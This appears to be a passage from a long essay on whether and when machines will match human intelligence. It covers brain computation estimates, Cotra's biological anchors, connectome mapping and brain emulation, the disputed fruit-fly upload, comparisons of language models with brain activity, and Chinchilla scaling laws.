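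Matching a brain also takes enough memory. At one byte per synapse, a brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and a B200 chip holds about 0.19 terabytes. Storing one brain would therefore take at least 500 chips, even if one chip could do the arithmetic. Those 500 chips could then run hundreds of copies of the brain from the same stored weights, which would lower the cost per copy, as long as the copies didn't each keep learning separately.

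The common claim that brains are far more efficient than computers depends on how much computation a brain performs. A B200 chip draws about 1,000 watts and performs 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. A brain that does the work of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, about 20 times as many. If the right figure is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain is about 2,000 times as efficient as the chip, and if it is 10¹³, the chip is more efficient. At any of these figures, the electricity for a machine that matched the brain would be affordable. Even 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take about 45 chips, which use about $4.50 of electricity an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, less than most employers in rich countries pay a person. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s the electricity would cost about $90,000 an hour, so anyone who accepts the highest estimates has an economic objection to brain-scale machines, at least with present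 chips.

Dettmers drew a stronger conclusion from his estimate, that a technological singularity is unlikely this century. The fastest supercomputer of 2015 managed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test meant to resemble practical work, so speeds would have to double about 21 times to reach his estimate of 10²¹. He thought each doubling might take three years, because the links that carry data between chips were improving slowly, which put the date at 2078. He expected neural networks to run even more slowly than the test, because their chips must exchange so much data, so he thought a date after 2100 was possible.

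The bottleneck was real, but engineers have dealt with it much faster than Dettmers expected. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about 16,000 chips each sustained some 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 6 × 10¹⁸. The arithmetic was less precise than in the 2015 test, but this matters little for neural networks. Performance had doubled 13 times in nine years, while Dettmers's slow rate allowed for three doublings. Seven or eight more would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s, and even at three years each, that would happen in the 2040s. So even if his estimate of the brain is right, his hardware argument no longer supports answering "no" for this century unless progress in chips nearly stops.

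### From running a brain to training one

In 2005 IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Moravec's figure for the brain, but nobody had a program that made it intelligent. Developers now get such programs by training, which takes far more computation than running the result, so it is better to compare computers with all the computation a person's brain does while growing up and learning. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Blue Gene/L would have needed about 300 years to perform that much computation, while the Memphis cluster would need about seven hours at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

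In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI. The term means AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows how much computation that training would take, so she estimated it from several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

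The lowest anchor, the lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP, assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is a rough total for all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution, and assumes that developers would have to repeat evolution's whole search. For anchors in between, Cotra imagined a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain, and used scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would need. The training total depends heavily on how long the network must run before it gets feedback. Suppose it uses 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10¹⁴ examples. If an example lasts one second, as when a model guesses the next word, training takes 10³⁰ FLOP. If an example lasts 12 days, as a small business decision might, training takes about 10³⁶ FLOP. For another anchor between the extremes, Cotra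 used the amount of information in the human genome as a guide to the network's size.

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that companies would spend much more. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent, the evolution anchor 10 per cent, and most of the rest to the neural-network anchors in between. This produced an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050 and a roughly 80 per cent chance by 2100. In 2022 she revised the even-chance date to about 2040.

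Developers have already passed the lifetime anchor. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. How many human lifetimes that makes depends on the estimate of the brain:

| Basis of the estimate | Brain, FLOP/s | 10⁹ seconds, FLOP | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
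|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike counting, low end | 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| Spike counting, high end | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| The network of Beniaguev and colleagues for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.00001 | 0.00025 |

GPT-4 knew more facts than any person, but it could not have replaced a capable 30-year-old in most jobs. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to match such a person with the methods of 2023. One likely reason is that evolution has shaped the brain a child is born with, while a language model starts from random weights. The brain may also learn more from each operation than present training methods do. Neither explanation rules out the higher anchors, and Cotra had already put little weight on the lifetime anchor.

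If the highest estimate is right, no machine has yet had anything close to a lifetime's computation, and one could argue that we can therefore learn nothing from GPT-4's failure. But the same estimate implies that GPT-4 learned to write fluent essays and working programs with a hundred-thousandth of the computation that a person uses by the age of 32. If so, machines can acquire a good deal of human ability without matching the brain's computation, and the high estimate is a weaker reason to expect a long wait.

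### Does the brain tell us anything about algorithms?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since around 2000, rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount one uses is no guide to the amount the other needs. A brain also consumes about 20 watts, he pointed out, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A machine with poor algorithms could use far more computation than a brain and achieve little, while one with better algorithms than today's might need far less. He also noted that the method has a poor record, since Moravec had used it in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

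This is a strong objection to using an anchor as a date. Cotra's forecast depends on how she weighted the anchors, and she chose those weights using her judgement about how machines learn, which she could not get from biology.

Carlsmith makes a more limited claim, which the objection doesn't refute. He compares himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has one old bridge to study. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge there. A better design might need far fewer, and someone could know the count without knowing how to build one. Similarly, a sound estimate of the brain's computation shows how much is enough to run a human-level mind once somebody has the software. Large language models already suggest that some of what people do takes less computation. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each word fragment and produces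 100 fragments a second runs at about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

Finding the software is the harder part, and the evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the only biological limit on how much computation that might take. Even that amount might be reached this century. Going from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 10⁴¹ takes 52 doublings. If prices and algorithms both kept improving at about the rates Cotra assumed, the effective computation that a fixed budget buys would double every 15 months, and 52 doublings would take 65 years, until 2088. It is doubtful that chips can improve for that long. The limit could also be too low, because it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which animals evolved, and it doesn't allow for any luck that evolution needed. On the other hand, researchers may need less computation than evolution did, because they can plan ahead,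 as Chalmers noted, and they can also copy what works and study brains directly.

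## Could an intelligent machine be made by copying a brain?

If the hardware is nearly good enough and the software is missing, one option is to copy the software from a brain, as Chalmers's emulation argument assumes people will eventually do. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes how people might scan a particular brain in detail and build a working software model from the scan. A faithful copy of a competent adult's brain would cross the general-competence threshold even if nobody knew why it worked.

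A simulation of a brain only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them by the same rule that determines the brain's next state from its current state and input, at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was gone.

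Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that researchers could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, if they had a complete list of its parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Emulation would take three steps: mapping the wiring, measuring how the neurons behave, and running the model.

### Mapping the wiring

To map a brain, researchers preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the pictures and traces every nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

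John White and colleagues published the first wiring map of a whole nervous system in 1986, for the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*. Their computer's 64 kilobytes of memory were too little for the task, so they traced the fibres on printed photographs with coloured pens. The work took 15 years and combined slices from five worms. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 a neuron in 2025 dollars, compared with roughly $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. Better microscopes and software have also made much larger maps possible.

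| Map | Neurons | Share of the animal's brain | Neurons in a human brain, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | About 300 | Whole nervous system | 290 million |
| Adult fruit fly (FlyWire), 2024 | 139,255 | Whole brain | 620,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | About 120,000 | 0.2% | 720,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex, 2024 | About 16,000 | 0.00007% | 5.4 million |

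The maps of the two cortex samples are less complete than they look in the table, because people have checked only a small fraction of the mouse neurons and 104 of the human ones. The next mouse projects are meant to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse's brain.

At $100 a neuron, a map of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price per neuron has halved about every five years since 1986, and if that continued, the map would cost $10 billion in the late 2070s and $1 billion in the 2090s. But this trend is based on two prices for two very different animals, and the cost also depends heavily on how much checking people still have to do.

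In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for having people check the results, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software makes so many fewer mistakes that checking now costs about as much as imaging, which would reduce the total to $400–600 million. Images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 times as much storage. If costs rose in proportion, a human map would cost $0.8–1.7 trillion. Wellcome's plan for the mouse needed 20 electron microscopes running for five years. With the same scaling, a human brain would need 20,000 running for 10 to 14 years.

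Researchers will therefore need a much faster way to image the tissue. One candidate is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Similar light-based systems have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, although at lower resolution. Dead tissue can also be preserved, so researchers can take as long as they need. The obstacles to a human connectome are mostly cost and speed.

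### What the map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is but reveals little about its chemistry, which helps determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. A map of a dead brain also can't show plasticity, the way connections change as an animal learns. And it misses neuropeptides, chemicals that can spread beyond the synapse and alter how other neurons respond. Even the worm has genes for more than 300 of them.

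An experiment on the worm showed that these omissions matter. In 2023 Randi and colleagues used light to switch on neurons in the worm's head while recording the others, and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring predicted, because some travelled outside the synapses.

So researchers also need recordings from living brains. The most common method makes neurons glow when they are active, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, whereas a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. No recording has yet captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae, half the neurons in the worm and 1 per cent of those in the mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect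 physical limits to rule out complete recordings of mammal brains for the foreseeable future. They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour. They would then use what they learn to fill in the missing data for larger brains, but nobody knows yet whether this will work.

The worm is the best-known example of the difficulty. Forty years after White's map, no one has built a digital worm that does everything a real one does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to simulate the whole animal. Its programmers had the connectome but lacked electrical measurements for most of the worm's ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's voltage, so they borrowed values from other species. Their worm can crawl, but it can't yet follow a scent or learn. BAAIWorm, a more recent model, also senses its surroundings and moves in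 a realistic zigzag.

### Running the model

Computers can already run very large networks of simple neurons. In 2012 IBM simulated 530 billion, about six times as many as a human brain has. Popular Science (2013) reported that the simulation ran 1,500 times slower than real time. IBM had no human connectome to copy, and nobody expected the simulation to think. Zanichelli and colleagues now see memory and the links between chips as a bigger constraint than arithmetic. They allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron. If human neurons needed the same, simulating a human brain would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes of memory. That is more than one byte per synapse would take, but companies already run computers with enough memory.

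The Human Brain Project shows the risk of starting with this step. Henry Markram, its first leader, said in 2009 that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union launched the project in 2013 with a planned budget of about a billion euros. A year later, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the project shifted towards brain atlases, shared software and new kinds of computer. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced useful tools but not a simulated human brain. One of its researchers wrote in *Not Ready for Real Neural Nets*, a paper from Middlesex University, that the project's hardware could run 500 million simple neurons in real time, but "we don't really know how to take advantage of that."

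Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 Philip Shiu, later a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his colleagues built a working model from the fly connectome. Each model neuron simply adds up its inputs until it fires, gradually losing charge between inputs. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and a neuron's chemical type determines whether it excites or inhibits the next one. By activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons, Shiu and his colleagues correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding. They also used the model to identify a circuit that flies use to clean their antennae.

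This is good evidence that wiring alone can explain some behaviour, and that an emulation may not need to simulate every molecule. But feeding and grooming are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch. The model's connections never change, so it can't learn, and learning is a large part of what makes a human brain worth copying.

### Has anyone emulated a fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) wrote that the company had connected a model like Shiu's to a simulated body and that the result had "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed the simulated fly moving around a virtual world. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, the model had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

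Neuroscientists quickly asked how the brain model could be moving the legs. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains that the model seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord, and that the first announcement came without data or a write-up. In a real fly, much of the circuitry that coordinates walking lies in the nerve cord, outside the brain. If the model had no nerve cord, something other than the copied brain must have been coordinating the legs. Eon then explained that it had combined existing models of the brain and the body, which made the critics more doubtful. Even Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

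Two weeks after the announcement, another group released a deliberately absurd counterpart, *The digital sphinx*, in which a network with a worm's wiring controls a fly's body. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful behaviour, until the fly moved convincingly. Worms have no legs, so the ability to coordinate six of them must have come from the training. The experiment shows that a lifelike video is very weak evidence of a faithful copy of a brain. It doesn't prove that Eon's fly worked in the same way, since the company says it used brain data where others had used training.

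A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies, and check whether their behaviour changes the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues want the field to adopt such tests. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful copies of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "likely a few decades away". Since nobody expects full recordings of a human brain, that estimate is only plausible if researchers learn to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure.

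### Could neuroscientists understand a microprocessor?

Engineers could also study the brain for its principles and use them to build something simpler. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal such principles. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. They had its full wiring diagram and a simulation of its 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as its behaviours.

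Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential for one game but not for the others. These transistors only perform small logical operations that the game happens to need, but a neuroscientist might mistake them for "*Donkey Kong* transistors". The researchers also looked for transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, and for rhythms across whole regions of the chip. They found many patterns, but these didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

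The result is a serious problem for anyone who expects larger data sets to yield the brain's algorithms automatically, because Jonas and Kording had better data than any neuroscientist has, though methods that fail on a chip may work better on a brain. It is less of a problem for emulation. The simulated chip played the games because its makers knew the wiring and the exact behaviour of every transistor, which supports Sandberg and Bostrom's view that a copy can work without an overall understanding. But nobody knows the behaviour of a brain's parts that exactly, and if an emulation went wrong, people who didn't understand it would struggle to find the fault.

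### Eliasmith's forecast

Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo, hoped to use the brain's design without copying any particular brain. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015), he predicted that machines would match or surpass an average person within fifty years. His laboratory had built Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that could do eight tasks, such as counting and copying handwritten digits. He based this prediction on better theories of the brain, generous funding and neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons in hardware to save power.

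Eliasmith assumed that the number of neurons a machine could run in real time would grow tenfold every five years. The hardware has roughly kept up, although he had expected systems with billions of neurons by about 2018. Stanford's Neurogrid ran a million neurons in 2013, and Intel's 2024 system, Hala Point, has room for 1.15 billion. Brain models have grown more slowly. The 2018 version of Spaun had about 6 million neurons, according to GESDA's *Artificial Cognition*.

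Eliasmith also expected neuromorphic chips to become the standard hardware for artificial minds, because conventional computers would need too much power. But the leading AI systems of 2026 still run on conventional digital chips, and Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025) were still working out how to build large-scale neuromorphic systems. Eliasmith thought the Human Brain Project had enough money to ensure "a good measure of success". The project's record supports the objection Hill made in *Future Games*, a commentary published alongside his essay, that money guarantees nothing and that good hardware and good brain theory might both be necessary but still not enough.

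Eliasmith also misjudged the method. Some researchers already believed that back-propagation, the standard way to train neural networks, would be enough if the networks were large enough, but he was not convinced. Developers then used it to train large language models, which can do far more than Spaun and contain no map of any brain. Machines may still match people by 2065, as he forecast, but language models or their successors could do so before brain models do.

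## How alike are brains and language models?

Training may have led language models to work like brains, even though nobody copied a brain to build them. If the two use similar mechanisms, researchers may already have most of what intelligence requires. If brains rely on something that models lack, machines may need it too, or they may be able to do the same work another way.

### Predicting brain activity from a language model

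Researchers usually compare a brain with a language model by giving both the same text. Suppose a volunteer reads several hundred sentences in a scanner that tracks activity in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue. A model processes the same sentences while researchers record the output of its units. Using most of the sentences, they find the weighted sum of unit outputs that best fits the recorded activity in each block. They then use the same weights to predict the brain's response to the remaining sentences. The model's "brain score" measures how accurate those predictions are.

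Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. Two were brain scans of people reading short passages or listening to five-minute stories. The third came from electrodes in patients who read sentences one word at a time. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicted the recordings best overall. On the passages and sentences, it reached nearly 100 per cent of the highest score that noise in the data allowed, but on the stories it reached 32 per cent. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is also built for prediction.

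For the passages, even a model that scored 100 per cent would explain only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings, because noise limited the correlation between predicted and recorded activity to 0.32.

Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded brain activity from nine patients with implanted electrodes while they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The activity carried information about a word before the speaker said it. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and models both predict the next word, register surprise when the prediction is wrong, and represent each word according to its context.

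Other explanations are possible. Brain activity just before "teeth" may partly reflect the words "brush your", because neighbouring words are related. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests that models get high brain scores because learning to predict words leads them to discover many generally useful features of language. The brain could represent the same features without having learned them by prediction.

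Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found a more basic problem when they reanalysed Schrimpf's three datasets. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other, whatever the person is reading. The earlier studies had split the sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used to fit the weights. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that used only how close together in time the scans were, with no information about language. With random splits, it predicted the scans better than GPT2-XL did.

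They then kept each passage together, so that no passage appeared in both the fitting and the test. GPT2-XL now explained only 3 to 4 per cent of the variation in the passage recordings, and simple features could account for much of that:

| Features, each row adding to the one above | Share of GPT2-XL's fit explained, experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
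| Word meanings, ignoring context | 81% | 90% |
| Which sense of an ambiguous word applies | 86% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

GPT2-XL did no better than chance on the stories. Feghhi and colleagues caution that they did not test datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where the more complex features might matter more.

Newer tests also find a match that is hard to interpret. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. If prediction were the reason for the match, measures of how surprising each word was should have explained which layers of a model fitted the brain best, but they did not. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied much stricter controls, such as shifting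 a model's activity in time, and found that they could explain all 146 of the apparent matches he tested. But his test may be too strict, because in one dataset even recordings from other people's brains failed a similar comparison.

Brain scores are therefore weak evidence that brains and models compute the same way. They mostly suggest that both represent which words are present and roughly what those words mean. Any system that handles language well would probably have to do this.

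### Language and thought in the brain

Brain research also gives a reason to doubt that learning language is enough for intelligence. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought*, review evidence that people speak and reason with largely separate brain areas. A network on the left side of the brain becomes active when people read, listen or speak, whatever the language. It responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic puzzles or work out what a computer program does. Some people who lose nearly all their language after a stroke can still do sums, play chess and reason about causes.

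This evidence comes mostly from adults, so people may still need language to learn some kinds of thinking. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and her colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a full language. They held jobs and handled money, but they often made mistakes when they had to match or report exact numbers above three.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to machines in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. They use "formal competence" for knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" rather than "is". "Functional competence" is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, a grasp of the situation and social sense. They judged that the models of the time had largely mastered formal competence in English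 but were unreliable in functional competence. They expected machines to need separate mechanisms for the two, which might emerge in training or have to be built in.

Later models have weakened the pessimistic reading of this work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used "reasoning model". Developers train such models to write out long chains of steps and reward them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model of this kind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. So a system that began as a text predictor can learn to reason well, at least where someone can check the answers. But it needed further training to do so, as Mahowald and colleagues had suggested. It also reasons largely by writing, whereas people who have lost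 their language can evidently reason without it.

### A workspace inside a language model

Language models may already be developing separate mechanisms during training. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, specialised systems do most of the brain's work unconsciously. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all the other systems can use it. People can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

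Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, the language model made by their employer, Anthropic. At each layer, the model's state is a long list of numbers. They worked out which changes to these numbers would make the model more likely to produce a given word, now or later, and averaged the effect over a thousand varied texts. The resulting patterns represented concepts that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did. These patterns accounted for at most about 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

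They carried the steps of silent reasoning. When Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a test of 50 such questions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70 per cent of the time. In another test, Claude read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in its language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

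Suppressing the strongest of these patterns throughout much of the model left Claude able to write fluently, judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on questions that required two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. This is roughly the reverse of what happens to the stroke patients, who lose their language but keep their reasoning. The suppression also harmed translation and summaries, though, so the division does not exactly match the one between language and thought. Claude did much better on mathematics problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

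Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call it a landmark but list important differences between Claude and the brain. Loops between brain regions sustain the human workspace and keep running when a person is doing nothing. A language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word fragment, and stops when it has nothing to read or write. Information also enters the human workspace suddenly and competes for room there. Claude does something similar with ambiguous input. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names, the early layers represented the mixture, and the layers from about two-fifths of the way through settled on one country. It is still unclear whether this involves the same kind of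 competition as in the brain.

The finding doesn't show that Claude has experiences, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it does. The method also misses concepts that take more than one unit of the model's vocabulary to express. *J-Space*, a blog post on Hugging Face, includes a small reproduction on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. If the finding holds up, it is more encouraging for current methods than any brain score, because the workspace emerged in training without anyone designing it, probably because it is useful for flexible reasoning. Other features of the brain might emerge in the same way.

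### Learning from fewer words

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 11 trillion words. At that rate, a child would need well over a million years to hear as many.

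The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. In 2023 the winning entries did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding, so a model does not need trillions of words to learn the structure of English. No entry came close to a full-sized model's knowledge of law, medicine or programming, which 100 million words could hardly contain. In the 2024 competition, entries that used more computation tended to do better, which suggests that developers can partly make up for a shortage of text by using more computation on the text they have.

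One explanation for the remaining gap is that children also see, touch and move, and can ask questions. The 2024 competition let entrants train on pictures as well as text, but none of them beat the organisers' own models. Children born blind also learn to speak, so vision can't be essential. Another explanation is that evolution gives the brain a head start. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) point out that animals are born with most of the skills they need or pick them up from very little experience.

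A machine that learns inefficiently can still become competent where there are plenty of examples or where it can generate its own practice, as in mathematics. Inefficient learning is a bigger obstacle in work with few examples, such as running a new kind of business or repairing equipment that exists in only one factory.

### Remembering after training

People learn throughout their lives, but a language model's weights normally stop changing once its developers release it. The model can use the text it is currently processing, called its context. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play it, but a new conversation starts without that knowledge. In mid-2026, Dehaene and Naccache still listed this lack of lasting learning among Claude's differences from people. Claude has no episodic memory (memory of particular past events) because a conversation leaves its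 long-term connections unchanged.

Developers work around the problem by having the model save notes and look them up later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but much less well for skills that take practice. Updating the weights would be closer to what brains do, but giving every user separate weights would be expensive, and training a network on new material alone often damages what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Brains seem to avoid this forgetting by storing new events quickly in the hippocampus and replaying them, so that the cortex learns them gradually alongside older knowledge. Some researchers are trying similar combinations of fast and slow learning in machines. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2024) describes a model with a memory module that keeps adjusting its weights as it reads.

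The case of Henry Molaison suggests how much lasting memory matters. In 1953 surgeons removed most of his hippocampus to treat his epilepsy, and afterward he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. His scores on intelligence tests stayed normal, but he needed care for the rest of his life. A model without lasting memory may likewise do very well on tests that fit within its context and still fail to learn a job over several months. This is a serious gap in general competence, but it does not look impossible to fix by 2100.

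### Should machines match animals first?

Zador and 26 other researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, argue that human reasoning rests on abilities that animals have been evolving for over 500 million years, such as moving around, handling objects and coping with surprises. They think developers should have started with these abilities rather than with abstract thought, which evolved recently. If reasoning does rest on them, most of the work in building general intelligence is matching an animal, and the remaining step to a person would be much smaller.

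An artificial animal would pass a proposed "embodied Turing test" if its behaviour were indistinguishable from that of a real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump from tree to tree. Developers could start with worms and flies and work up to primates, using robots or simulated bodies and comparing their behaviour with recordings of living animals. In 2022 no system was close to passing.

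The argument is right that perception and movement are hard, and progress with robots and driving has been slower than progress with text. It is less convincing about the order in which machines must acquire abilities. Zador and colleagues expected language models to keep struggling with causal reasoning and physical common sense because they had no experience of the world. Later models became much better at written problems of both kinds without first learning animal skills such as building a nest or looking after young.

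How much the embodied test matters depends on which tasks count as general competence. A machine could do every job people do at a screen and still fail the squirrel's test. Such a machine would not meet Gubrud's definition of AGI, because much industrial and military work requires a body.

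## What do the results of machine learning show?

Developers have made language models larger, trained them on more text and, more recently, rewarded them for correct answers. They did this without first building a machine that matched a squirrel's abilities. Researchers can measure the results much more directly than they can measure a model's resemblance to a brain.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the model they went on to build:

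error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of word fragments in its training text.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited size and text, because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra error that comes from a limited number of weights.
- B/Dᵇ is the extra error that comes from a limited amount of text.

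Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from their results as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. An error of 1.8 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻¹·⁸, or about 17 per cent.

Each row in the example below has ten times as many weights and ten times as much text as the row above, so it takes 100 times the training compute.

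| Weights | Word fragments | Training compute, FLOP | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Error | Typical probability of the right fragment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.03 | 0.08 | 1.80 | 16.5% |

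The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.45, the second by 0.22 and the third by 0.11, so each reduction is about half the one before.

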